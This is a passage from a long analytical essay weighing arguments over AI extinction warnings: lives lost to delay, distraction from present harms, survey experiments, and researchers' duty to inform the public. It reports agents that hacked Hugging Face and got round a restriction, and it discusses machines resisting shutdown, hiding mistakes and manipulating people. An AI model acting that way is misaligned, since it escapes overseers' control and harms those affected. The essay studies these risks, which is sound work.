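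The disagreement continued in private. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that after a White House lunch at the end of September, Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he spoke in such extreme terms in public. He answered that it was important to be truthful with the public about what the models can do and not to play down the risks. Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's safety concerns by saying that the whole industry should put into practice the principles the companies were agreeing to that day. By late October, Curi was reporting in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that AI's leaders had become "a monumental political liability".

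These events don't fit the argument's third step very well. The warnings of September 2026 came from the heads of the leading companies and reached a huge audience, yet the president rejected a slowdown within days. Some members of Congress did respond. Representative Lori Trahan promoted a bill for oversight of advanced models, and another bill would pause advanced AI development until safety rules exist. Both bills target the most capable systems, which suggests that at least some lawmakers distinguish frontier models from products like medical scanners.

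Even without a new law, patients or drivers could miss out on AI's benefits by declining to use it. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blames public distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" rather than on threats to jobs or privacy. But Roytburg also observes that AI is one of the least trusted technologies and perhaps the most widely adopted in modern history. Distrust, whatever its source, evidently hasn't kept people from using AI.

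Huang was more conciliatory in March 2026, when he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). This is sensible advice about tone, but it doesn't help someone who believes that AI may kill everyone, because any accurate statement of that belief is likely to scare people.

*Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huang also worries that warnings will persuade graduates not to become software engineers just when the country needs more of them. Huang gave no evidence that this had happened. His example also depends mainly on warnings about jobs, which he grouped with warnings about extinction and called equally "ridiculous". Students who hear that programmers will soon be unemployed have a reason to study something else, but hearing that nobody knows how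 to control advanced AI might lead them to work on the problem.

### What a year's delay would cost

Road deaths show why the argument deserves an answer even if its supporters haven't shown that warnings delay anything. The World Health Organization puts these deaths at about 1.2 million a year. Purely as an illustration, if driverless cars did all the world's driving, had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and reduced deaths in the same proportion, they would save about 984,000 lives a year (0.82 × 1.2 million). Each day's delay would then mean about 2,700 more deaths.

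A real delay would almost certainly cause fewer deaths than that. A car that is much safer than human drivers in one city may do worse on unfamiliar roads or in bad weather. About nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, where many of the victims are on foot or on motorcycles and few people could afford a driverless car. Even where injury crashes fall by 82%, deaths may not fall by the same percentage. Better roads and automatic brakes will also prevent some of these deaths even if driverless cars are delayed.

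The figure stays the same even though nobody could replace every car at once. Suppose driverless cars take over another tenth of the world's driving each year for ten years. If they start a year late, their share is ten percentage points lower in each of those ten years than it would have been. That adds up to one full year of the benefit, so the delay leads to just as many deaths, spread over a decade.

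The calculation gives an upper bound on the lives that could be lost to a year's delay from any cause. To blame warnings about superintelligence, someone would have to show that they delayed driverless cars, and by how much. But even a one-week delay could mean up to about 19,000 lives lost.

Those lives also have to be weighed against whatever the delay prevents. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a year's delay that led to 984,000 deaths would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 8,300. Of the researchers who answered Kruel, Finin put the chance of extinction from badly built AI at one in a thousand. On his estimate, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed about an eighth of the risk. Nilsson put it at one in ten thousand for this century, and on his estimate the delay would lose more lives than it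 saved even if it removed the risk completely.

This comparison includes only people alive today, and estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to base a policy on the exact threshold. But it shows that the argument from lost benefits fails if the danger is large enough, so its supporters can't dismiss the size of the danger as a distraction.

### Russell's two replies

Russell thinks Etzioni and Zuckerberg have the argument backwards. If AI had no potential benefits, he says, nobody would have a reason to develop it, so there would be no danger of a superhuman machine. He adds that if people fail to control the risks, there will be no benefits. He asks whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity".

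He had already used the nuclear comparison in 2016, when he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni's complaint was like accusing engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity, and that it didn't even apply to Bostrom, who expects "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment" if people succeed in controlling AI. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't respond to the nuclear comparison.

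Russell shows that someone can mention a risk without being against AI. This doesn't refute the claim that warnings frighten people, because a lawmaker may panic whatever the speaker thinks of AI's benefits. Atkinson had already accepted that Musk wasn't a Luddite, and blamed him anyway.

Russell's more important claim, that there will be no benefits without safety, is too sweeping. Software that reads medical scans would keep helping patients even if nobody ever learned to control a superintelligence, as long as nobody built one. Russell is right about narrow AI only if a failure of strong AI would destroy narrow AI's benefits too. Human extinction would do that. A smaller disaster could also do it if it turned the public against AI in general, roughly as Russell thinks reactor accidents turned people against nuclear power. But then Russell, like ITIF, is assuming that a frightened public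 won't distinguish one kind of AI from another. They disagree about whether a warning or an accident is more likely to frighten the public.

Atkinson thought the risk would take care of itself, because people would never build human-level machines unless they were "largely safe". The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell replies that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. If Russell is right, Atkinson can't rely on engineers to make AI safe while discouraging them from discussing how it might go wrong.

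### Whether narrow and strong AI are still separate

Describing narrow and strong AI as separate things was accurate in 2016. The AI100 panel found no "general purpose" AI and reported that each application took years of specialised research. Atkinson wrote that virtually all AI was narrow, and Etzioni called existing systems "narrow savants". A lawmaker who restricted medical software out of fear of superintelligence would have been confusing the two.

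Many of AI's benefits and most of its feared risks now come from the same general models. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) discusses extinction in connection with Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, which people use for everyday work, though it reports that experts generally agree these systems aren't plotting to end the world. Ma notes that coding agents let engineers write far more software than before. OpenAI's agents used closely related skills to hack Hugging Face. Engineers can't easily remove the dangerous part, because an agent that is good at finding and fixing security flaws is also good at finding ones to exploit.

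Industry leaders are also blurring the terms "AI" and "superintelligence". *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". If that name catches on, people who hear a warning about superintelligence will assume it refers to the product on their phone.

Some useful AI is still narrow. Inverse described Tesla's Autopilot as able to do little beyond driving a car. A law that restricted the training of the most capable general models could leave alone such systems and specialised software for reading scans. The road deaths that self-driving cars might prevent are therefore a dramatic example but a weaker objection to such a law than to vague laws that cover anything called AI.

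The argument from lost benefits is stronger where the benefits come from general models. If a government slows the development of those models, it also delays what the next ones would contribute to medicine or software, even if lawmakers understand the technology perfectly. But Russell's reply about safety is also stronger for general models, since a hospital would benefit little from a model that hides its mistakes from the staff.

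How much people would lose from a slowdown also depends on what slows down. According to The Next Web, roughly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Using such tools wouldn't require withdrawing models already in use, so patients and engineers would keep the benefits they have but wait longer for new ones.

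## Whether warnings draw attention away from present harms

Etzioni and Huang dislike warnings about extinction because they think AI does a great deal of good, and Huang would like people to be less afraid of it. Other critics dislike the same warnings because they think AI is already doing a great deal of harm through biased decisions, fraud, false information and lost jobs. These critics would like people to fear those harms instead, and most of them want stricter laws. They make the distraction claim, which is that talk of catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms.

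### The critics of 2023 and 2026

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that was much stronger than its first. It called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 2,000 people signed, including Bengio and Musk.

Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their 2021 paper, which used "stochastic parrots" as a name for language models that string likely words together without understanding them. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wrote that the letter ignored how companies exploit workers and take data to build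 their products, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes a product sound like an independent agent and takes the blame off the company that built it. They could be right about this even if the letter didn't distract anyone from present harms.

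The journal *Nature* joined the critics that June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues summarise its two main reasons in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One was that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other was that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

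The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors had dismissed a danger they lacked the expertise to rule out. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. His principle doesn't settle how much attention extinction deserves, but it does show that calling the subject a distraction requires some view of how likely extinction is. Much of the disagreement about distraction is about the size of the danger, since time spent on extinction will seem wasted to someone who puts the chance at zero but not to someone who puts it at 10%.

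In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors objected to the one-sentence statement of May 2023. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the industry leaders who signed the statement really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This argument has lost some of its force because several of those leaders have now asked for a slowdown, though they haven't shut down their data centres.

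The complaint returned in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. In a post viewed more than 37 million times, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, defended Coxon against attacks on his character but rejected the forecast. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of such talk has mainly made the frontier labs richer and more powerful, because each new warning brings in billions from investors. He considers this concentration of power highly dangerous in itself.

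Marcus may be right about the power, but he gives little evidence that the warnings caused it. Swoboda and colleagues examined the same idea and found no evidence for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were spreading. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings, since it impressed investors and alarmed other people. Lennard (2026) mentions in passing, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026.

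Lennard, who writes for The Intercept, is suspicious of the timing. The executives called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Whatever they believe, Lennard argues, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms that everybody already knows about. (Whether companies spread fear for gain is a separate question, since a sincere warning could distract people just as well.)

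In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He wants urgent legislation on fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine elections. He also objects to reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they hacked Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

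This applies the 2023 argument about blame to a real case. Mitchell's account makes OpenAI look more careless and weakens any claim that the agents beat a well-built defence, but it doesn't make their behaviour less worrying. Even if OpenAI was at fault, people the agents could harm still need to know about the danger.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the mildest version of the complaint in an Axios interview that November. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but he also has a thousand other worries about things that are already going to happen. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help their workers instead of replacing them, and he wants people to discuss how AI is damaging schools but could also become a universal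 tutor. He thinks that if the panic becomes entirely about death, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

### Public concern, lawmakers' time and research money

Warnings about extinction might draw attention away from present harms in three ways. They might make the public less concerned about those harms, take up time that lawmakers would otherwise spend on them, or take money from research on them. Evidence about one of these effects is of little use in judging the others, because a voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money.

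Unlike most of the critics' essays, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explains how the distraction would happen. People and institutions have limited attention, and they look to each other to decide what deserves it, so public discussion tends to settle on one subject at a time. This is plausible, but it leaves open which subjects would get less attention. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction might drop one about biased hiring software, or it might drop celebrity news.

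*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two opposing psychological theories of worry. One is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear reduces the old ones. The other is that becoming anxious about one threat makes people more anxious about others. The evidence is mixed. In one good test, described in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after the pandemic had begun. The respondents' concern about climate change had hardly fallen. If a pandemic had so little effect, a few headlines about superintelligence seem unlikely to stop people worrying about their jobs, though concern about climate change had had decades to develop.

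### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern directly in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments involved 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

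Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

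Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The researchers asked up to three questions about each: whether AI was capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They added the last two questions after the first experiment because they realised that answers about capability might mix likelihood with impact.

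The warnings worked, in the sense that people who read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. On a five-point scale their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. The distraction claim predicts that their ratings for present harms would fall. These are the differences from the control group:

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
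|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would the impact be? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
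| How large would the impact be? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Six of the seven differences are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the adjusted test. The one negative difference, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly misses the threshold. It could be a real contrast effect, because people may find biased software less momentous after reading about the end of humanity. But the third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it. The numbers there imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the true effect in that experiment probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Chance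 doesn't easily explain the gap between the two results, but differences between the experiments might. Half of the second group was British, and its members rated only one statement of each kind, while the third group rated them all.

Participants also rated present harms far above catastrophe, both in how capable AI was of causing them and in how likely they were, even straight after reading about extinction. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps many of them didn't take the catastrophe literally, or perhaps they rated harms such as losing a job so high that the ten-point scale left little room above them.

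When the paper appeared, Narayanan said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Hoes was more cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Her caution is right, because reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. If the coverage of 2023 had already made everybody less concerned about present harms, it would have affected the control group as much as the others, and the experiment would have missed the effect. Participants also don't have to choose between dangers when they rate them. Someone can give two dangers nine out of ten each, but may write to their representative about only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age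 of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that warnings distract individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose between messages about AI. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Repeated choices produce a ranking even when people would have called every message important.

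Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. So when messages compete directly, extinction ranks below the harms it is said to crowd out. The test didn't measure whether hearing about extinction makes someone less responsive to a message about jobs, which is the distraction claim. The authors also work for campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, and the ranking supports the strategy they recommend.

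Trippenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. They collected all this data before the warnings of September 2026, which reached far more people than those of 2023. Nobody has repeated the experiments or the message tests since.

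### News coverage and lawmakers' time

The news covered extinction less than the critics' complaints suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% covered harm to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.24% covered existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

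These figures are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, and the model sorted a fair number incorrectly. Allaham and colleagues also counted a front-page story and a paragraph on page 12 equally. Still, only enormous errors could have made a large share of the coverage look like 7%.

Other evidence comes from a late-2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues rely on heavily. It first appeared on an online forum where many readers think AI could well cause human extinction, and its writer works in AI governance and is closer to their view. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Both works therefore come partly from people with a stake in the answer, though anyone can check most of the facts they cite.

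The 2023 analysis found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen since that spring's warnings. Several prominent critics of the warnings, including Emily Bender and Narayanan himself, gained Twitter followers faster than before, so the quarrel may have made them better known. A statistical model of the search data found mostly negligible effects in either direction, with the main exception that people searched somewhat less for copyright when interest in extinction was high. The model assumed that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and the analysis called this evidence weak.

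Policymakers didn't neglect present harms either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the largest American AI policy of that year, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms could divert legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes. He vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, partly because he thought it focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller ones.

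The best counterexample is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could handle the other harms better. That is a fair reason for an international summit to concentrate on global dangers, but a government distracted from present harms would give the same reason. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it conceded that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

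In American states, enthusiasm for AI seems to draw more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction does. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied all 18 reports that state committees on AI had published. The committees consistently gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be cursory and vague. The number of state AI laws nevertheless rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024.

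None of this can show what lawmakers would have done without the warnings. ChatGPT gave them a reason to act on present harms at the same time as it gave other people a reason to warn about extinction. If nobody had mentioned extinction, perhaps states would have passed 200 laws, or perhaps 90. The record rules out the strong claim that warnings stopped lawmakers from dealing with present harms, but lawmakers could easily have lost a modest amount of time to the warnings without the record showing it.

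### Whether the worries help each other

Many people who fear catastrophe reply that worries about AI reinforce each other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME a few months after the one-sentence statement, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that work on present harms can also help prevent extinction. The reply has some experimental support. In the first experiment, reading about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. But the effect was weaker in the third, so it is safer to say that the worries coexist.

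The reply is more convincing about laws. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a campaign over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also help with a model that escapes from its developer's control. Similarly, in Ball's example, if OpenAI's engineers left a route to the internet open, a law holding the company responsible for its security would satisfy both Melanie Mitchell and many of the people she disagrees with. Narayanan came to think that the two camps had benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

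However, a shared law isn't guaranteed. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that public anger about chatbots might produce only age limits. The camps also sometimes want different things. Swoboda and colleagues, who generally reject the distraction claim, concede that cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might be a priority for one camp and useless to the other. A shared law also wouldn't answer the complaint of Gebru and colleagues that talk of digital minds excuses the people who build them. Campaigners could address that complaint by naming the company whenever they describe what its system did.

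### Research money

The claim about research money is the one that nobody has properly tested, and the one where a trade-off is easiest to imagine. A doctoral student who spends four years studying how to control superintelligence isn't spending them on biased medical software, and a research council that funds one proposal has to turn down another.

The 2023 analysis looked at grants from two American foundations that support work on present harms and found no sign that this funding had fallen. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford also gave $1.1 million over two years to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten philanthropies announced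 that they would spend more than $200 million on efforts to deal with present harms.

These grants show that the critics' own funders were still supporting them a few months later. But foundations often take longer than that to change what they fund, and Ford was never likely to switch to funding work on superintelligence. The grants are also no evidence about universities, government research agencies or the companies' own ethics teams, where most of the competition for money and staff would take place.

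Marcus estimates that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, or perhaps more. How much this took from work on present harms depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. A donor who gives to prevent human extinction might otherwise have given to prevent pandemics or nuclear war, in which case research on bias lost nothing. But a university that moves a post from AI ethics to AI safety takes that post away from work on present harms.

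To find out how often warnings draw resources away from research on present harms, researchers would have to add up budgets and jobs by subject, across many funders and for several years before and after 2023, and ask the funders what they had turned down. They would also need to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which increased spending on nearly everything to do with AI. Growth in research on both present harms and future dangers would not refute the claim that warnings divert resources, because research on present harms could have grown less than it would have without them.

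## The case that researchers owe the public an account

The argument that AI researchers owe the public an account starts with the risk they are creating, which the public will bear and never agreed to. The researchers know more about this risk than anyone else does, and they can't show that it is negligible. They must therefore tell the public what could go wrong and what they are doing about it, even if they would rather talk about something else. This argument differs from those that consider only the effects of warnings, such as lives lost to delay or money taken from other research.

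The last step relies on a principle people readily accept in medicine. A surgeon must tell patients what an operation might do to them before they agree to it, even if the subject is upsetting or most operations go well. Whether the principle applies to AI depends on the earlier claims in the argument, each of which is a little less simple than it sounds.

### Makers, experts and bystanders

Wiener reached a similar conclusion long before most of his colleagues had to. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he wonders whether his first duty might be to tell others about socially harmful material. He decided to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the possibilities and dangers of new developments.

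Wiener's 1960 article explains why scientists can't put off telling the public. People can in theory always criticise what a machine does, he wrote, but a fast machine may finish before they understand it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. People who can't interfere once a machine has started, he argued, had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. Wiener asked scientists to use their full imagination to work out where their new powers might lead, though he admitted that they could only partly succeed, because science develops over generations and each scientist sees a small piece of it.

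Not all AI researchers create the risk. Someone who improves software for reading medical scans contributes little to superintelligence, while a capability researcher at a frontier lab works on more or less the thing people fear. The boundary is blurry because labs borrow useful methods from anywhere. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which the computer scientist David Krueger co-wrote, argues that AI could become an existential risk without reaching human level or becoming general. On that view, more researchers owe the public an explanation, though the duty must still be much heavier for some than for others.

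Researchers know most about how their systems work, but they may not know most about the danger. In *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), which New Scientist printed as *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger wrote that as a newcomer he had assumed his seniors must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he thought the main reasons were cultural and historical, and that AI researchers were often ignorant of the arguments for existential risk. He has since grown more alarmed, and in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with Henri Mattila, he calls extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. If Krueger is right about his colleagues, they need to study the danger before they can give the public the account they owe.

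The public's lack of consent is easier to establish. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did at least ask, whereas Sam Altman hasn't asked eight billion people whether OpenAI may take risks with their lives. Häggström accepts that a new AI model might do far more good than saving someone five minutes, but the possible loss is also vastly greater. According to Krueger, many people might deploy a system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone.

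It is less clear what consent would look like. Häggström points out that no large engineering project would ever go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. If a majority decides, the people it outvotes haven't consented. He settles for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Such consent requires an account of the risks, because voters can't agree to a risk that nobody has described to them.

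The remaining argument is that researchers can't show the risk to be negligible. Russell complains that sceptics haven't explained why superintelligent machines will necessarily stay under human control. He wants the AI community to "own the risks and work to mitigate them", starting with those from the standard practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. He considers the risks more than minimal but possible to overcome. Krueger adds that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system will kill everyone.

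The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, has already put this duty in writing. Every member must follow its current code of ethics, adopted in June 2018. Members must report signs of risks that might result in harm, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They must also tell the appropriate parties about a system's limitations and potential problems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must keep reassessing them as people use it, "or it should not be deployed", a rule that seems to apply to every frontier model.

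Researchers who dislike warnings can quote the same code, which says that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". The roboticist who told Kruel he was no futurist could have cited its rule that members work only in their areas of competence. But under that rule, a member who lacks some expertise must tell the employer or client, which is different from dismissing the danger. A bigger gap is that the code gives no clear instruction to a researcher who thinks her field may build something dangerous in ten years. It mainly concerns actual systems, and "the appropriate parties" may be a manager. Members should also inform the public about the vulnerabilities of computer systems, but only "as appropriate to the context and one's abilities".

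### What "cannot rule out" has to mean

Very few dangers can be ruled out. Häggström observes that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Yet pedestrians don't owe the world an explanation. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, noting that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. One reply is that people are building AI, unlike aliens. This explains who would have to answer for a danger from AI, but it doesn't show that the danger exists.

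Critics often ask how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. Ng wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a week after the one-sentence statement of 2023, that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". The Conversation's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* argues that scientists have a duty to name and describe the dangers specifically. Several people have tried to do this. Russell explained why a machine with an ordinary objective might resist shutdown, and Krueger suggested that AI could displace people economically and, through manipulation, politically. According to openparliament.ca, Bengio told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody has a crystal ball" but that computer science can explain how each of the bad scenarios might happen.

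A plausible mechanism for disaster isn't enough to justify an inquiry, since a novelist can invent one. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb saw a clear way it could end life on Earth, by starting a chain reaction that set fire to the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that three of them investigated and found this very unlikely. Their report, dated 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded, still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments. AI researchers also have mechanisms for disaster, but they lack a theory comparable to the one that let the physicists calculate whether the reaction would spread.

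Warning signs make a mechanism for harm more credible, especially if people described it before the signs appeared. OpenAI's agents got round a restriction to succeed at a task. This was a small but real example of what Russell had predicted in 2019, though it didn't come close to endangering humanity.

Another question is how large the probability has to be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat this as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other threats. Häggström warns that a company can't apply such a limit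 separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

Saying that we "cannot rule out" a danger should mean that somebody has described a mechanism, that systems have begun to behave in ways it predicts, and that nobody has good grounds for calling the probability tiny. Strong AI meets this standard, unlike crossing the street. The standard can be fairly low because meeting it only obliges researchers to explain themselves. A ban would be a much greater burden, so a government should want better evidence before imposing one.

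### Conitzer on recursive self-improvement

In 2016, Conitzer described his colleagues' reluctance to discuss superintelligence. He took up the subject himself in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). As a simple test, he acted as an ordinary user and asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt that gave no real detail, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. Conitzer was surprised by how much of the work the system could do without help, though the small model it trained was poor and he doesn't claim that AI can already design a successor better than itself.

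In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group had to list concrete, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were modest, such as making computer systems harder to hack, but one was a deep understanding of how to align much more advanced AI with the good of humanity. Somebody also wanted to make sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

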